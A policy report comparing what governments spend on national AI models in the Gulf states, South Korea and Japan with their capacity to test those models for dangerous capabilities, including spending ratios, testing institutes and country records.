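Mismatched periods turn up in real figures too. Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI between 2013 and 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. It states both periods clearly. But a reader who divided one number by the other would conclude that private investment was 14 times as large, when the figure is about 170 if the public money is first averaged over its twelve years. (Even that is rough, because an average over twelve years says little about what the government was spending by the end.)

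Data centres are the hardest item to handle. Leaving them out understates the cost of building a model, since training a large model requires chips, but counting them in full overstates it when they also do other work. The Index includes a $3.54 billion cloud system in Abu Dhabi meant for running AI services as well as training models, and a €25 million section of a French supercomputer that does ordinary scientific computing as well as AI. The best approach is to count only the share of computing time that goes to the national model. Where that share is unpublished, it is more honest to give two ratios, one with the data centre and one without.

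Private money complicates the comparison even for projects that are plainly about models. South Korea gave grants for A.X K1, but SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips itself, and the total cost is not public. The ratio covers what the state chooses to pay for, so it should exclude the company's money. That money still matters for safety, because a model's abilities depend on everything that went into it, including what the company paid for.

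Sometimes the public money comes from another country. The University of Cape Town has a grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, for a shared computing centre, and the public funders are British and Canadian. The grant is part of a wider partnership worth about $78 million. Counting that total as South Africa's spending would overstate the grant by a factor of almost 19 and attribute the money to the wrong country.

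Many budgets are not public. When a model-building project has no published budget, CNAS looks for a documented route by which public resources reach it and for signs of its size, such as the number of chips. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a project exists, but it adds nothing to the spending totals, which are therefore too low. Some testing may also take place inside intelligence or defence agencies whose budgets are secret. A missing figure for either model-building or testing means that nobody has published one, not that spending is zero.

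If a government actually spends nothing on testing, the ratio cannot be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. A country with one $250,000 language model would look as bad as a country with a billion-dollar programme. It is better to say that there is no testing budget and give the model-building figure on its own.

No single ratio is the right one, because the cost of a test depends on the model's abilities and how hard testers have to work to draw them out, and it doesn't rise in step with the cost of training. A ratio of 100 might be adequate in a country with one weak model and a good team, while a ratio of 5 might be poor if the testing money goes to people who have never tested whether a model can help with weapons. Differences in pay also distort comparisons between countries, since a budget that hires ten engineers in London would hire more in Delhi, while chips cost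 much the same in both. The ratio is most useful when tracked over time within one country, as a sign of whether its testing budget is keeping up.

### Institutes that exist on paper

A government can announce an institute, appoint a director and join international meetings long before anyone there tests a model. A large membership is also weak evidence of testing capacity. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST set up a consortium on AI safety, which grew to about 280 member organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not shared records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders couldn't tell what it had been doing. The consortium may still have done useful work, and it is separate from CAISI, which does test models. But someone measuring capacity by the number of organisations would have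 counted it as a large addition to America's total.

CNAS deals with the same problem in model-building by classifying each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. Testing institutes need a similar classification, which could show whether an institute has only been announced, or has funding, technical staff or a completed test. Without this, a new institute with no staff counts for as much as Britain's, and the gap between building and testing looks smaller than it is.

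### The country record

No single figure is enough for a fair comparison, so the country record contains the same seven facts for every country. These facts cover most of what matters.

**Testing body.** This entry records the name and status of the government body that tests models, if there is one, and whether it answers to the ministry that pays for the national model.

The number of **technical staff** who can design and run tests, excluding policy advisers and press officers, is probably the best single sign of capacity, because a government can announce a budget faster than it can hire specialists. None of the World Internet Conference's 130 questions is about this number.

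The yearly budget figure needs the period it covers and, if possible, the share spent on testing models. The budget is also the denominator of the spending ratio.

**Legal powers.** Some bodies can demand information, require a test or stop a release, while others can only ask. A government may not need a new law to test national models, since it could make testing a condition of its grant. A record should therefore include the funding terms as well as the statutes.

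**Access to models.** Testers may get a model before its release or only afterwards, and with its safeguards switched on or off. Legal powers don't always bring quick access, as the EU's slow negotiations over Mythos show, and Britain has gained access through voluntary agreements instead.

**Network membership.** This is easy to check but weak evidence of skill, because a member need not have tested anything alone.

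**Published danger tests of its own national model.** This is the only item in the record that covers what a government has done rather than what it could do. A test counts only if it evaluates dangerous capabilities and is carried out by someone other than the developer. The published account should also explain how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. If no such test has been published, the government may have tested the model in secret or decided that it was too weak to need testing. The record should note which of these the government claims, if either.

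## The Gulf: large model programmes and the question of a state tester

The United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment in sovereign AI that CNAS has tracked. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also pay for national models. None of the three Gulf states belongs to the Network of government evaluators. But the UAE has a state laboratory that tests AI systems, so whether the Gulf has its own tester depends largely on what that laboratory looks for.

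### The models and their owners

Falcon, the best-known Gulf model, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trains it from scratch. TII is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026). In 2023 TII released a 180-billion-parameter Falcon, very large for an open-weight model at the time.

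TII has since turned to smaller models. The Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion parameters, and later research has produced specialised versions with as few as 90 million, as Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, said in October 2026 that TII had at first competed at the frontier. He now thinks 70 or 80 percent of companies' needs don't require an extremely large model.

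Two other Emirati lines come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. They trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, from scratch with the American chip company Cerebras, and its first version in 2023 had 13 billion parameters. K2 Think, which followed in September 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. MBZUAI and G42 built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The university has also trained K2 models from scratch, so the name alone doesn't reveal whether a model has inherited Qwen's abilities. (Moonshot's Kimi K3 is unrelated.)

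The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) originally built Saudi Arabia's ALLaM on Llama, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, now offers it among its products. HUMAIN released a 34-billion-parameter version with a chat application in August 2025. A year later it launched HUMAIN Voice, which lets people speak to AI in their own Arabic dialect, according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026).

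Qatar's effort is smaller. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, developed Fanar with money from the communications ministry. Fanar's first release included a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and a 9-billion-parameter one built on Google's Gemma.

These models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest Falcon-H1. Size is only a rough guide to ability, though, and a small model trained for one task can be very good at it.

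### Large sums, but not for models

The Gulf's AI budgets go mostly to chips and data centres. In mid-2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on $150 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, according to *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from MBRSG, a school of government in Dubai. The plans include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. A department that modernises government services sponsors the emirate's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

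Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reports Saudi plans for more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity. HUMAIN and the American chipmaker AMD intend to invest up to $10 billion in infrastructure. Amazon has promised over $5 billion, none of it Saudi public spending, for a Saudi cloud region.

None of these figures shows what Falcon, Jais, K2 Think, ALLaM or Fanar cost. We found no budget for models alone or for testing in any of the three states, so we can't calculate the spending ratio for the Gulf.

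### What the Emirati test lab looks for

In May 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council, the national authority for cybersecurity policy, announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab. The council governs the lab, while the American company Cisco and a local firm, Open Innovation AI, supply its technology. The lab was already operating when Open Innovation AI (2026) published the announcement.

The announcement lists six kinds of test:

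- whether a model is robust and safe
- whether attackers can get past its safeguards or slip it hidden instructions
- whether it leaks private data
- whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights
- what risks arise when an AI agent uses tools
- whether the system complies with Emirati rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity

A system that passes gets a national certification mark. Government bodies, banks, hospitals and energy companies can use the lab, and so can Emirati developers who want to show that a model meets national requirements before it goes on the market.

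Most of these tests protect the organisation that deploys the system. A bank, for example, needs to know whether a customer can trick its chatbot into revealing someone else's balance. A dangerous-capability evaluation would instead examine how a customer could harm other people with the model's help. The two partly overlap, because tests of whether users can get past safeguards matter for both, and tests of agents may reveal behaviour that is hard to control. But the announcement mentions no weapons specialists or uplift studies.

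The planned volume also suggests quick, automated checks. Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the lab to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year, and even 50,000 would be about 137 a day. Such checks may well catch common security faults, but a serious attempt to find the most dangerous thing a model can do takes far longer. Catching common faults is still valuable in a country that is adopting agents so fast. The federal government wants AI agents in half of its sectors, services and processes within two years, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

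The UAE's lab could generously be counted as an AI safety institute because it is a government facility that tests AI models, but that depends on whether it has its own technical staff or relies on its suppliers' engineers. Of the 67 countries with sovereign AI projects, at most twelve have set up or announced an institute, and including the UAE would raise that to at most thirteen. Even then, this evidence does not show that the UAE evaluates models for dangerous capabilities.

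The work of other Emirati bodies is further from testing models. The federal AI council promotes the use of AI in government and education. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Government) sets out principles such as safety, privacy and transparency. In October 2026 the government opened a laboratory for agentic AI (Al Bayan, *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية*, 2026). Its name suggests that it is meant to apply agents in public services, not to look for dangers in them.

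In July 2025, MBRSG proposed a UAE AI safety institute, arguing that the country's role in AI security had fallen behind its role in AI infrastructure. Searches by name found no sign that the government has since created one.

### Regulators in Saudi Arabia and Qatar

SDAIA is the Saudi body whose work is closest to state testing of AI models. It has taken a gradual approach to governance, starting with ethical principles and moving on to frameworks for adoption and risk management, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development*. It also has some evaluation experience from developing BALSAM, an index, with more than ten institutions. BALSAM has scored 20 Arabic-language models. It measures how well models handle Arabic, not whether they are dangerous, but it shows that Saudi institutions can jointly evaluate many models.

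SDAIA regards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across many tasks) as a scenario that calls for early preparation, even though nobody knows when it will arrive. The preparations include training people, strengthening regulation and assessing how advanced AI affects security. The security assessment could include dangerous-capability evaluations, but it could just as easily be a policy study.

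The kingdom's National Cybersecurity Authority would also be a natural choice to test models' hacking ability. It is best known for setting security rules for government bodies and critical infrastructure. A search found no Saudi state body that tests models for danger.

Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency runs specialised training courses, and The Peninsula's *Qatar strengthens digital infrastructure through AI training* (2026) reports on the seventh. Such courses are useful preparation for testing models but don't test them. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence is a more likely candidate for a state tester. The emir approved a cabinet decision creating it in October 2026, according to Al Arab's *«الاتصالات»: إنشاء المركز الوطني للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The centre appears to belong to the communications ministry, and it is unclear whether it will build models, promote them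 or test them. If it tests Fanar, it will be checking a model that its own ministry sponsored.

### Who else might test a Gulf model

Several other arrangements touch on AI safety in the Gulf. This section assesses each by whether anyone tests a Gulf model under it and reports the result to a Gulf government.

G42 and TII signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and G42 has since published a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The framework may lead to real tests, but G42 would be testing its own models. TII is also developing AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop agents from taking actions they shouldn't, though Al Bannai admits that it won't cover every case.

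TII helped to found TRACE, a technical standard meant to let outsiders check how an AI model was run without trusting its operator. The hardware produces a record of which model ran, under which policies and with what kind of data. This would help an inspector confirm that a ministry is running the model the lab approved. It can't show whether the approved model was dangerous, because the record doesn't cover what the model is able to do.

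Gulf universities have the technical skill for serious testing, but their leading groups also develop the models. MBZUAI helped build Jais and K2 Think, and researchers at Hamad Bin Khalifa University developed Fanar. Outside researchers have examined K2 Think since its release, but there is no sign they were working for a Gulf government.

American companies that sell AI models to the Gulf do their own testing. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). OpenAI tests its models, and British and American government evaluators have tested some of them too. These tests may give some reassurance to Emirati ministries that use ChatGPT, but they do not cover Falcon.

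Washington attaches conditions to chip exports mainly to keep the technology from unauthorised users. MBRSG describes binding commitments in the 2025 agreements to stop American technology from being diverted. Washington later raised the UAE's export status, which the head of Core42, G42's cloud company, said would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). In November 2026 the UAE signed an American-led declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI from theft and illicit transfer. Qatar was also at the ceremony, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

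A government can meet all of these conditions without examining what a model does. MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, built on a Chinese base model, only months after the 2025 agreements, which shows how little the conditions have to do with the models themselves. A joint American and Emirati working group on AI first met in April 2026 and could perhaps arrange tests, but there is no public sign that it has.

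Some of these arrangements involve testing and others involve reporting to a government, but none clearly does both for a Gulf model.

### The case for waiting

Gulf officials haven't set out a full argument against a dedicated testing body, but the case for giving weak models only light testing fits the region fairly well. K2 Think, for example, gets most of its abilities from Qwen, which anyone can already download. The systems most likely to be dangerous in the Gulf are foreign, and larger institutes already test some of them. The specialists a testing body would need could instead secure hospitals and power stations.

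Al Bannai's view of scrutiny partly supports this. He wants scrutiny to depend on where a system is used, so that an AI that writes emails gets less of it than one that makes decisions in a hospital or controls traffic. A lab that certifies systems before ministries and hospitals deploy them fits that approach well, but it is less suited to open-weight models because whoever downloads one decides how to use it.

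Recent Emirati work on cybersecurity is harder to reconcile with waiting. In September 2026 the Cyber Security Council and Open Innovation AI launched a specialised model that can find and assess software vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Open Innovation AI launch specialised cybersecurity model* (2026). They designed it for defenders and for use in controlled environments, which limits the risk. But attackers also look for vulnerabilities, and a specialised model can be good at finding them while remaining far behind the frontier in everything else. WAM's account mentions no test of how much the model would help an attacker. It may help no more than tools that are already free, but confirming that would require comparing them.

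The Gulf could also catch up quickly in general-purpose models. It has money and is acquiring a great deal of computing power, and TII has competed near the top before. Hiring and training a good testing team could easily take longer than training a model on chips that are already installed. This is a reason to set up a small team now, even if today's models raise few concerns.

### When the state owns, buys and regulates

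The conflict of interest is sharper in the Gulf than in countries where private companies build most of the models. In Abu Dhabi, the state owns Falcon's developer. The UAE's federal government is a major AI customer, and its Cyber Security Council writes security rules, governs the test lab and has now helped build a model. If that model goes to the lab for certification, the council will be judging its own product with software from its development partner.

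This overlap began before the lab opened. When Open Innovation AI (2025) announced its partnership with the council, the company's tasks included developing sovereign AI platforms and setting up security testing labs. Using one supplier for both has practical advantages, since people who build AI systems often know where those systems fail. But the supplier would gain little by finding its own platform unsafe.

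In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA developed ALLaM and also leads on governance. SDAIA says the country had eight large language models by 2025 and calls five of them world-leading, an assessment that partly covers its own work. The communications ministry has signed a partnership with HUMAIN to develop infrastructure and explore investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026). The crown prince chairs both HUMAIN and the fund that owns it, and as prime minister he also oversees SDAIA. A Saudi tester inside SDAIA would therefore answer to HUMAIN's chairman when testing the company's model.

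Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees Falcon's developer, has said that the organisation building a model shouldn't be the only one to declare it safe. He has called for independent reviews and common benchmarks, and he regards the ability to test a technology as part of what makes it sovereign. When the CNN journalist Becky Anderson asked him about a government that is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once, he acknowledged the tension but said that nobody would wait for a perfect system of governance.

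Separating the tester from the builder doesn't require a pause, even if he is right that nobody will wait. The UAE has a precedent in its nuclear regulator, which it set up before building its first reactor. An AI tester could report to an authority with no stake in Falcon, G42 or the Cyber Security Council's own model, and publish at least a summary of its findings.

State ownership has one large advantage for testing, which is easier access to models. Britain's institute has to ask private companies for their models, while a Gulf ruler can order a state-owned developer to hand one over before release, with its safeguards turned off. The Gulf governments could have access and computing power almost immediately, but they would still need people who know how to look for dangers and are free to report them.

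### The country records

In these records, "none found" means only that public sources turned up nothing.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | National AI Test and Validation Lab, under the Cyber Security Council; no dangerous-capability evaluation found | None found | None found; role of the new National Centre for AI unclear |
| Technical staff | No figure found | None found | None found |
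| Yearly budget for testing | No figure found | None found | None found |
| Legal powers | The council governs cybersecurity rules; no duty to submit models for danger tests found | SDAIA issues principles and frameworks; no power to require danger tests found | None found |
| Access to models | Developers can submit models before launch; no early access to foreign frontier models found | None found | None found |
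| Network membership | No | No | No |
| Published danger tests of its own national model | None found | None found | None found |

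## South Korea and Japan: national models alongside safety institutes

South Korea and Japan both pay for national models, and both have AI safety institutes that were founding members of the Network. A country with both can still have a gap if its institute never tests the national model, or tests it but has no say in what happens next. Korea's case is much better documented than Japan's, partly because members of its parliament have repeatedly asked for figures.

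### A contest to build Korea's model

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a project to build national AI foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt for particular uses. The ministry chose five teams, supported them with chips and data, and planned to drop the weakest until two remained. The target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

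The first teams were eliminated in January 2026. LG AI Research ranked first in all three parts of the evaluation, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026). SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage also advanced, while NC AI was eliminated on its scores. Naver Cloud, part of Korea's dominant internet company, was eliminated although it scored in the top four. The ministry required teams to do everything themselves, from designing the model to training it from blank weights, but according to a column in The Korea Herald, Naver Cloud's model used pre-trained image and sound components with links to Chinese entities.

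The ministry then let in a replacement, Motif Technologies, and dropped it in August despite its strong results on global benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scoring for that round:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average score | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
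| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif fell behind on usability. *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry had recruited 200 members of the public, matched to the population by age and sex, to try the four models. The three remaining teams, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, are competing for two places, and the ministry expects to name the finalists in February 2027.

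### Whether safety counted

Safety was not a separate scoring category, but OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that LG's management of AI risks earned good marks in the expert assessment. The published scores don't show how many of that assessment's 35 points depended on risk management. Only 2.4 points separated the best and worst teams in the assessment, so risk management probably had little effect on which teams advanced.

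OhmyNews also credits LG's model with strength in reliability and safety, citing its ninth place in the world on a measure of how well models avoid making things up. That quality is useful in offices and hospitals, but the measure doesn't test whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, and a model that rarely invents facts could be more useful to an attacker.

LG has published a safety test of its own. 민 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, '2025 AI 윤리 책무성 보고서' 발간*, describes 226 test items on Korean issues such as distortions of history and the Dokdo islands, which Korea controls and Japan claims. LG's K-EXAONE scored 96.1. The report also lists future hazards, including voice cloning for phone fraud and AI that affects the national encryption system. Listing hazards is a sensible start, but the test score measures whether the model gives acceptable answers on sensitive Korean subjects, and LG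 graded its own model.

Kim Myung-joo, who directs Korea's AI Safety Institute, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the national model project. There is no public information on what the institute tested in the competing models, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or what it found.

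There is also no sign that a bad result could have eliminated a team. The ministry treated independence from foreign components as pass or fail, and applied that rule to one of the best-known companies in the country. It could have set a similar rule for models that give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In August it had not settled the scoring for the third round and planned to consult the three teams about it, so it still had time to add such a rule.

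### A frontier programme and a security model

By autumn 2026, the ministry no longer thought the contest was enough. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027 on a separate programme to build a frontier model. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, cited cybersecurity threats as one reason. The original project will continue, but it now aims to get closer to the open-weight models used worldwide.

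The new programme is much larger. Bae said in July that Korean developers were getting support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics chips, while a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He estimated that the hardware alone would cost about 3.5 trillion won, three-quarters of what the ministry later requested.

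The plans are still vague. The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026) reported in September that the ministry wanted to put the money in an independent fund but had not decided the details. On 2 December the National Assembly passed the ministry's 2027 budget with the 9.4 trillion won the ministry had requested for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). It is unclear whether the frontier programme kept its full share.

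Two academics who spoke to Lee doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the other programme. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define "frontier model", since what counts as one will have changed by next year.

Success would also remove the usual excuse for light testing. Bae seems to take the danger seriously. In July he said frontier models are "almost like nuclear weapons", though he was explaining why governments want to control them, not calling for tests. The programme's details could still include a testing requirement.

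A third project may raise the question sooner. The ministry is training existing national models further on security data and examples of vulnerabilities to create a security model that can find weaknesses in software. In July Bae wanted it working in the public sector by the end of 2026. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼* that by October the official date was July 2027, and that he promised to bring it forward in stages.

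Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, thinks the government should decide whether it wants to use the national models or build a world-class cybersecurity AI (박, 2026, *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*). The choice also affects safety, because a very good security model would be valuable to attackers if it leaked, while a mediocre one would mostly waste money. Keeping the model inside government at first reduces that risk, but someone still needs to measure how much it would help an attacker before private companies get it. No one has publicly committed to doing so.

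### What the AI Basic Act requires

Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to developers of systems whose training computation passes a threshold that the government sets by decree. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. Other duties depend on how a system is used. For example, companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy.

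The law relies mainly on the developer's own assessment. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to stop or correct the breach. This could lead to a close examination of a model, but only after a breach is suspected. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

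The act also gives the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, but it doesn't require developers to hand over models before release. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that wanting to evaluate a company's model isn't enough to get access to it, and that Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. He also said the institute supplies evidence but cannot approve or stop a release, which is up to companies and the government.

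The ministry could make a full danger test of the national models a condition of its support without any new law. The institute's evaluation of the contestants shows that the ministry can get its testers access to the models when it wants to.

### Six testers and 42 models

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body under the science ministry. The same ministry pays for the national models, judges the contest and oversees the testers. Nothing suggests that it has pressured the testers, but a finding that one of its finalists was dangerous would embarrass it.

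Staff at the institute's laboratory in Seongnam, south of Seoul, test the latest Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents, according to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Judging by their subjects, these are dangerous-capability evaluations, but it is harder to tell how thorough they are.

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI safety institute has only six people doing technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, which suggests that its evaluations can't go very deep. The three countries may count staff differently, and Britain's figure looks broader, but Korea would still be far behind after a generous correction. Edaily also reports that the institute has much less money and computing power than its British, American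 and Japanese counterparts.

*'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute evaluated 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026. If those six evaluators had done nothing else for those sixteen months, each model would have had a little over two months of one person's time. That is plenty for automated benchmarks but very little for seriously testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

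For most of the 42, the institute published only the model's name and the subjects of the tests. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. People in the industry told 이 that one reason the institute published so little may be the burden of exposing how far Korean models, including those in the national project, trail the big foreign models. If they are right, the ministry's interest in its own contest is already affecting what the public learns about safety, even if it doesn't affect the tests.

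In June 2026 the institute released its first report with detailed results, from a joint exercise with Singapore, though without the models' names. Kim says the institute will now publish nearly everything unless the company concerned objects. Companies with bad results are the most likely to object, so this promise would be stronger for the national models if the ministry made publication a condition of its support.

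Access to foreign models may also improve. In the spring and early summer of 2026, the institute or its ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These cover testing methods, Korean-language evaluation and, in Anthropic's case, attempts to find faults in autonomous agents. Kim still named access as a problem five months later, so the agreements evidently don't guarantee access.

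He also wants more equipment. A realistic cyber test has to follow an AI agent from finding a weakness to breaking into a system, which takes many long runs and a lot of computing power. He has asked the government for an isolated facility, which Korean companies would share, where a test that goes wrong can't spread to other networks. He accepts that six people will never cover everything. Judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it gets teenagers addicted, so he wants specialist companies to do much of the testing.

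### Korea's spending ratio

Korea is unusual in having official figures for spending on both AI development and AI safety. Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament from the ruling party, obtained them from the ministry for an audit in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that the ministry's 2027 budget proposal allocated 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure (models, computing and data) and 27.4 billion won, about $20 million, to safety and trust.

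That is where critics get their ratio of 224. The larger figure includes 3.85 trillion won for servers, which will probably be used for more than the national models. Using a research budget instead would give a smaller number. The Korea Times' *Science ministry seeks nearly $2.2 bil. in ICT research budget next year* (2026) reports a request of 431.1 billion won for sovereign AI technologies, or 262 billion without the cybersecurity research.

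| Building money, 2027 proposal | Won | Ratio to 27.4 billion for safety and trust | Source for building money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI performance and infrastructure | 6.149 trillion | 224 | 박 |
| The same without the server purchase | 2.299 trillion | 84 | 박 |
| Frontier programme alone | 4.7 trillion | 172 | The Korea Times |
| Sovereign AI research without cybersecurity | 262 billion | 10 | The Korea Times |

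The figure of 172 comes closest to what the ratio is meant to measure, because the frontier programme exists to build a model. That figure would fall if the independent fund spread the money over several years. The lowest figure is the least convincing because it leaves out the chips.

All four understate the ratio in one respect. The 27.4 billion won also pays for work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so only part of it can go to testing models for danger. These figures do not include the institute's own budget.

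Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe* counted only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 as addressing potential harms, with a combined budget of about 1.4 billion won. Both belong to the media regulator, and neither tests models. The count is misleading because it leaves out safety work that doesn't both directly mention adverse effects and set aside money to address them. 박's growth figures imply that the science ministry alone had about 20 billion won for safety and trust that year.

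### Japan's programme and its institute

Japan at first spread its support among many developers. In February 2024, its industry ministry started GENIAC, a programme to help companies and research groups pay for computing to train models. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, trained an open model with 172 billion parameters from scratch.

At the end of 2025 the government turned to one much larger project. It reportedly planned to give about 1 trillion yen over five years, starting in fiscal 2026, to a new company that SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others were to set up. The company was to build a model with about 1 trillion parameters. The figure indicates the government's ambition, but actual spending may differ because plans of this size often change when yearly budgets are set.

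Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the industry ministry that also funds GENIAC, though other ministries help steer the institute's work. Its job is to study ways to evaluate AI safety, help develop standards, coordinate within the government and work with institutes abroad. In September 2024 it published two guides for companies testing their own systems, one on what a safety evaluation should cover and the other on red-teaming.

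The institute has gained some practical experience from joint tests with other members of the Network, but its mandate and early work mainly involve coordination and writing guides. It is unclear whether it has since begun its own dangerous-capability evaluations or tested any of the models the ministry supports.

Japan's AI safety institute reportedly had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, and the government wanted to double that soon and eventually reach about 200, like Britain's. If Japan does this and hires mostly engineers, rather than people to write guides and attend meetings, it will have one of the largest testing bodies in the world.

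Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance, but it sets no fines and doesn't require developers to submit models for testing. Japan's spending ratio cannot be calculated without a yearly spending figure for the institute. If the big project goes ahead as planned, a ratio of 100 would mean spending 2 billion yen a year on testing.

### The country records

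"None found" has the same meaning here as in the Gulf records. "Not established" is weaker and means that the question is still open because the current Japanese documents were not searched.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | AI Safety Institute, within ETRI, under the science ministry that funds the national models | AI Safety Institute, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the industry ministry that funds national models |
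| Technical staff | 6 evaluators (September 2026) | Not established; reportedly about 30 staff of all kinds at the end of 2025, with a target of about 200 |
| Yearly budget for testing | Institute's own budget not found; 27.4 billion won for all safety and trust work in the 2027 proposal | Not established |
| Legal powers | Institute can't approve or stop a release; ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the AI Basic Act | Government can investigate and give guidance; no duty to submit models |
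| Access to models | Evaluated the national contestants; agreements with three foreign developers, but no guaranteed access | Not established |
| Network membership | Yes | Yes |
| Published danger tests of its own national model | None found; institute says it did a safety evaluation, but the results are not public | Not established |

### Whether the institutes grew with the models

Officials in both countries could fairly say that these institutes are young and were meant to grow along with the models. Korea had no national contest when its institute opened, and nobody would expect a new institute to start with 200 people. A rising ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that testing is getting worse, because the cost of testing doesn't rise in step with the cost of models.

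The Korean budget figures support part of this. Funding for safety and trust grew from nothing in 2023 to 27.4 billion won in the 2027 proposal, but far more slowly than the performance and infrastructure funding it was supposed to keep up with. In the 2027 proposal, safety funding rose 36 percent, while performance and infrastructure funding rose 116 percent. Performance and infrastructure funding was 36 times safety funding in 2024, about 141 times in 2026 based on 박's growth figures, and 224 times in the 2027 proposal.

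Much of the jump in 2027 comes from buying 3.85 trillion won of servers, which a government doesn't do every year. The ratio may well fall when that purchase is over, but Korea will still have the servers and any models it trains on them.

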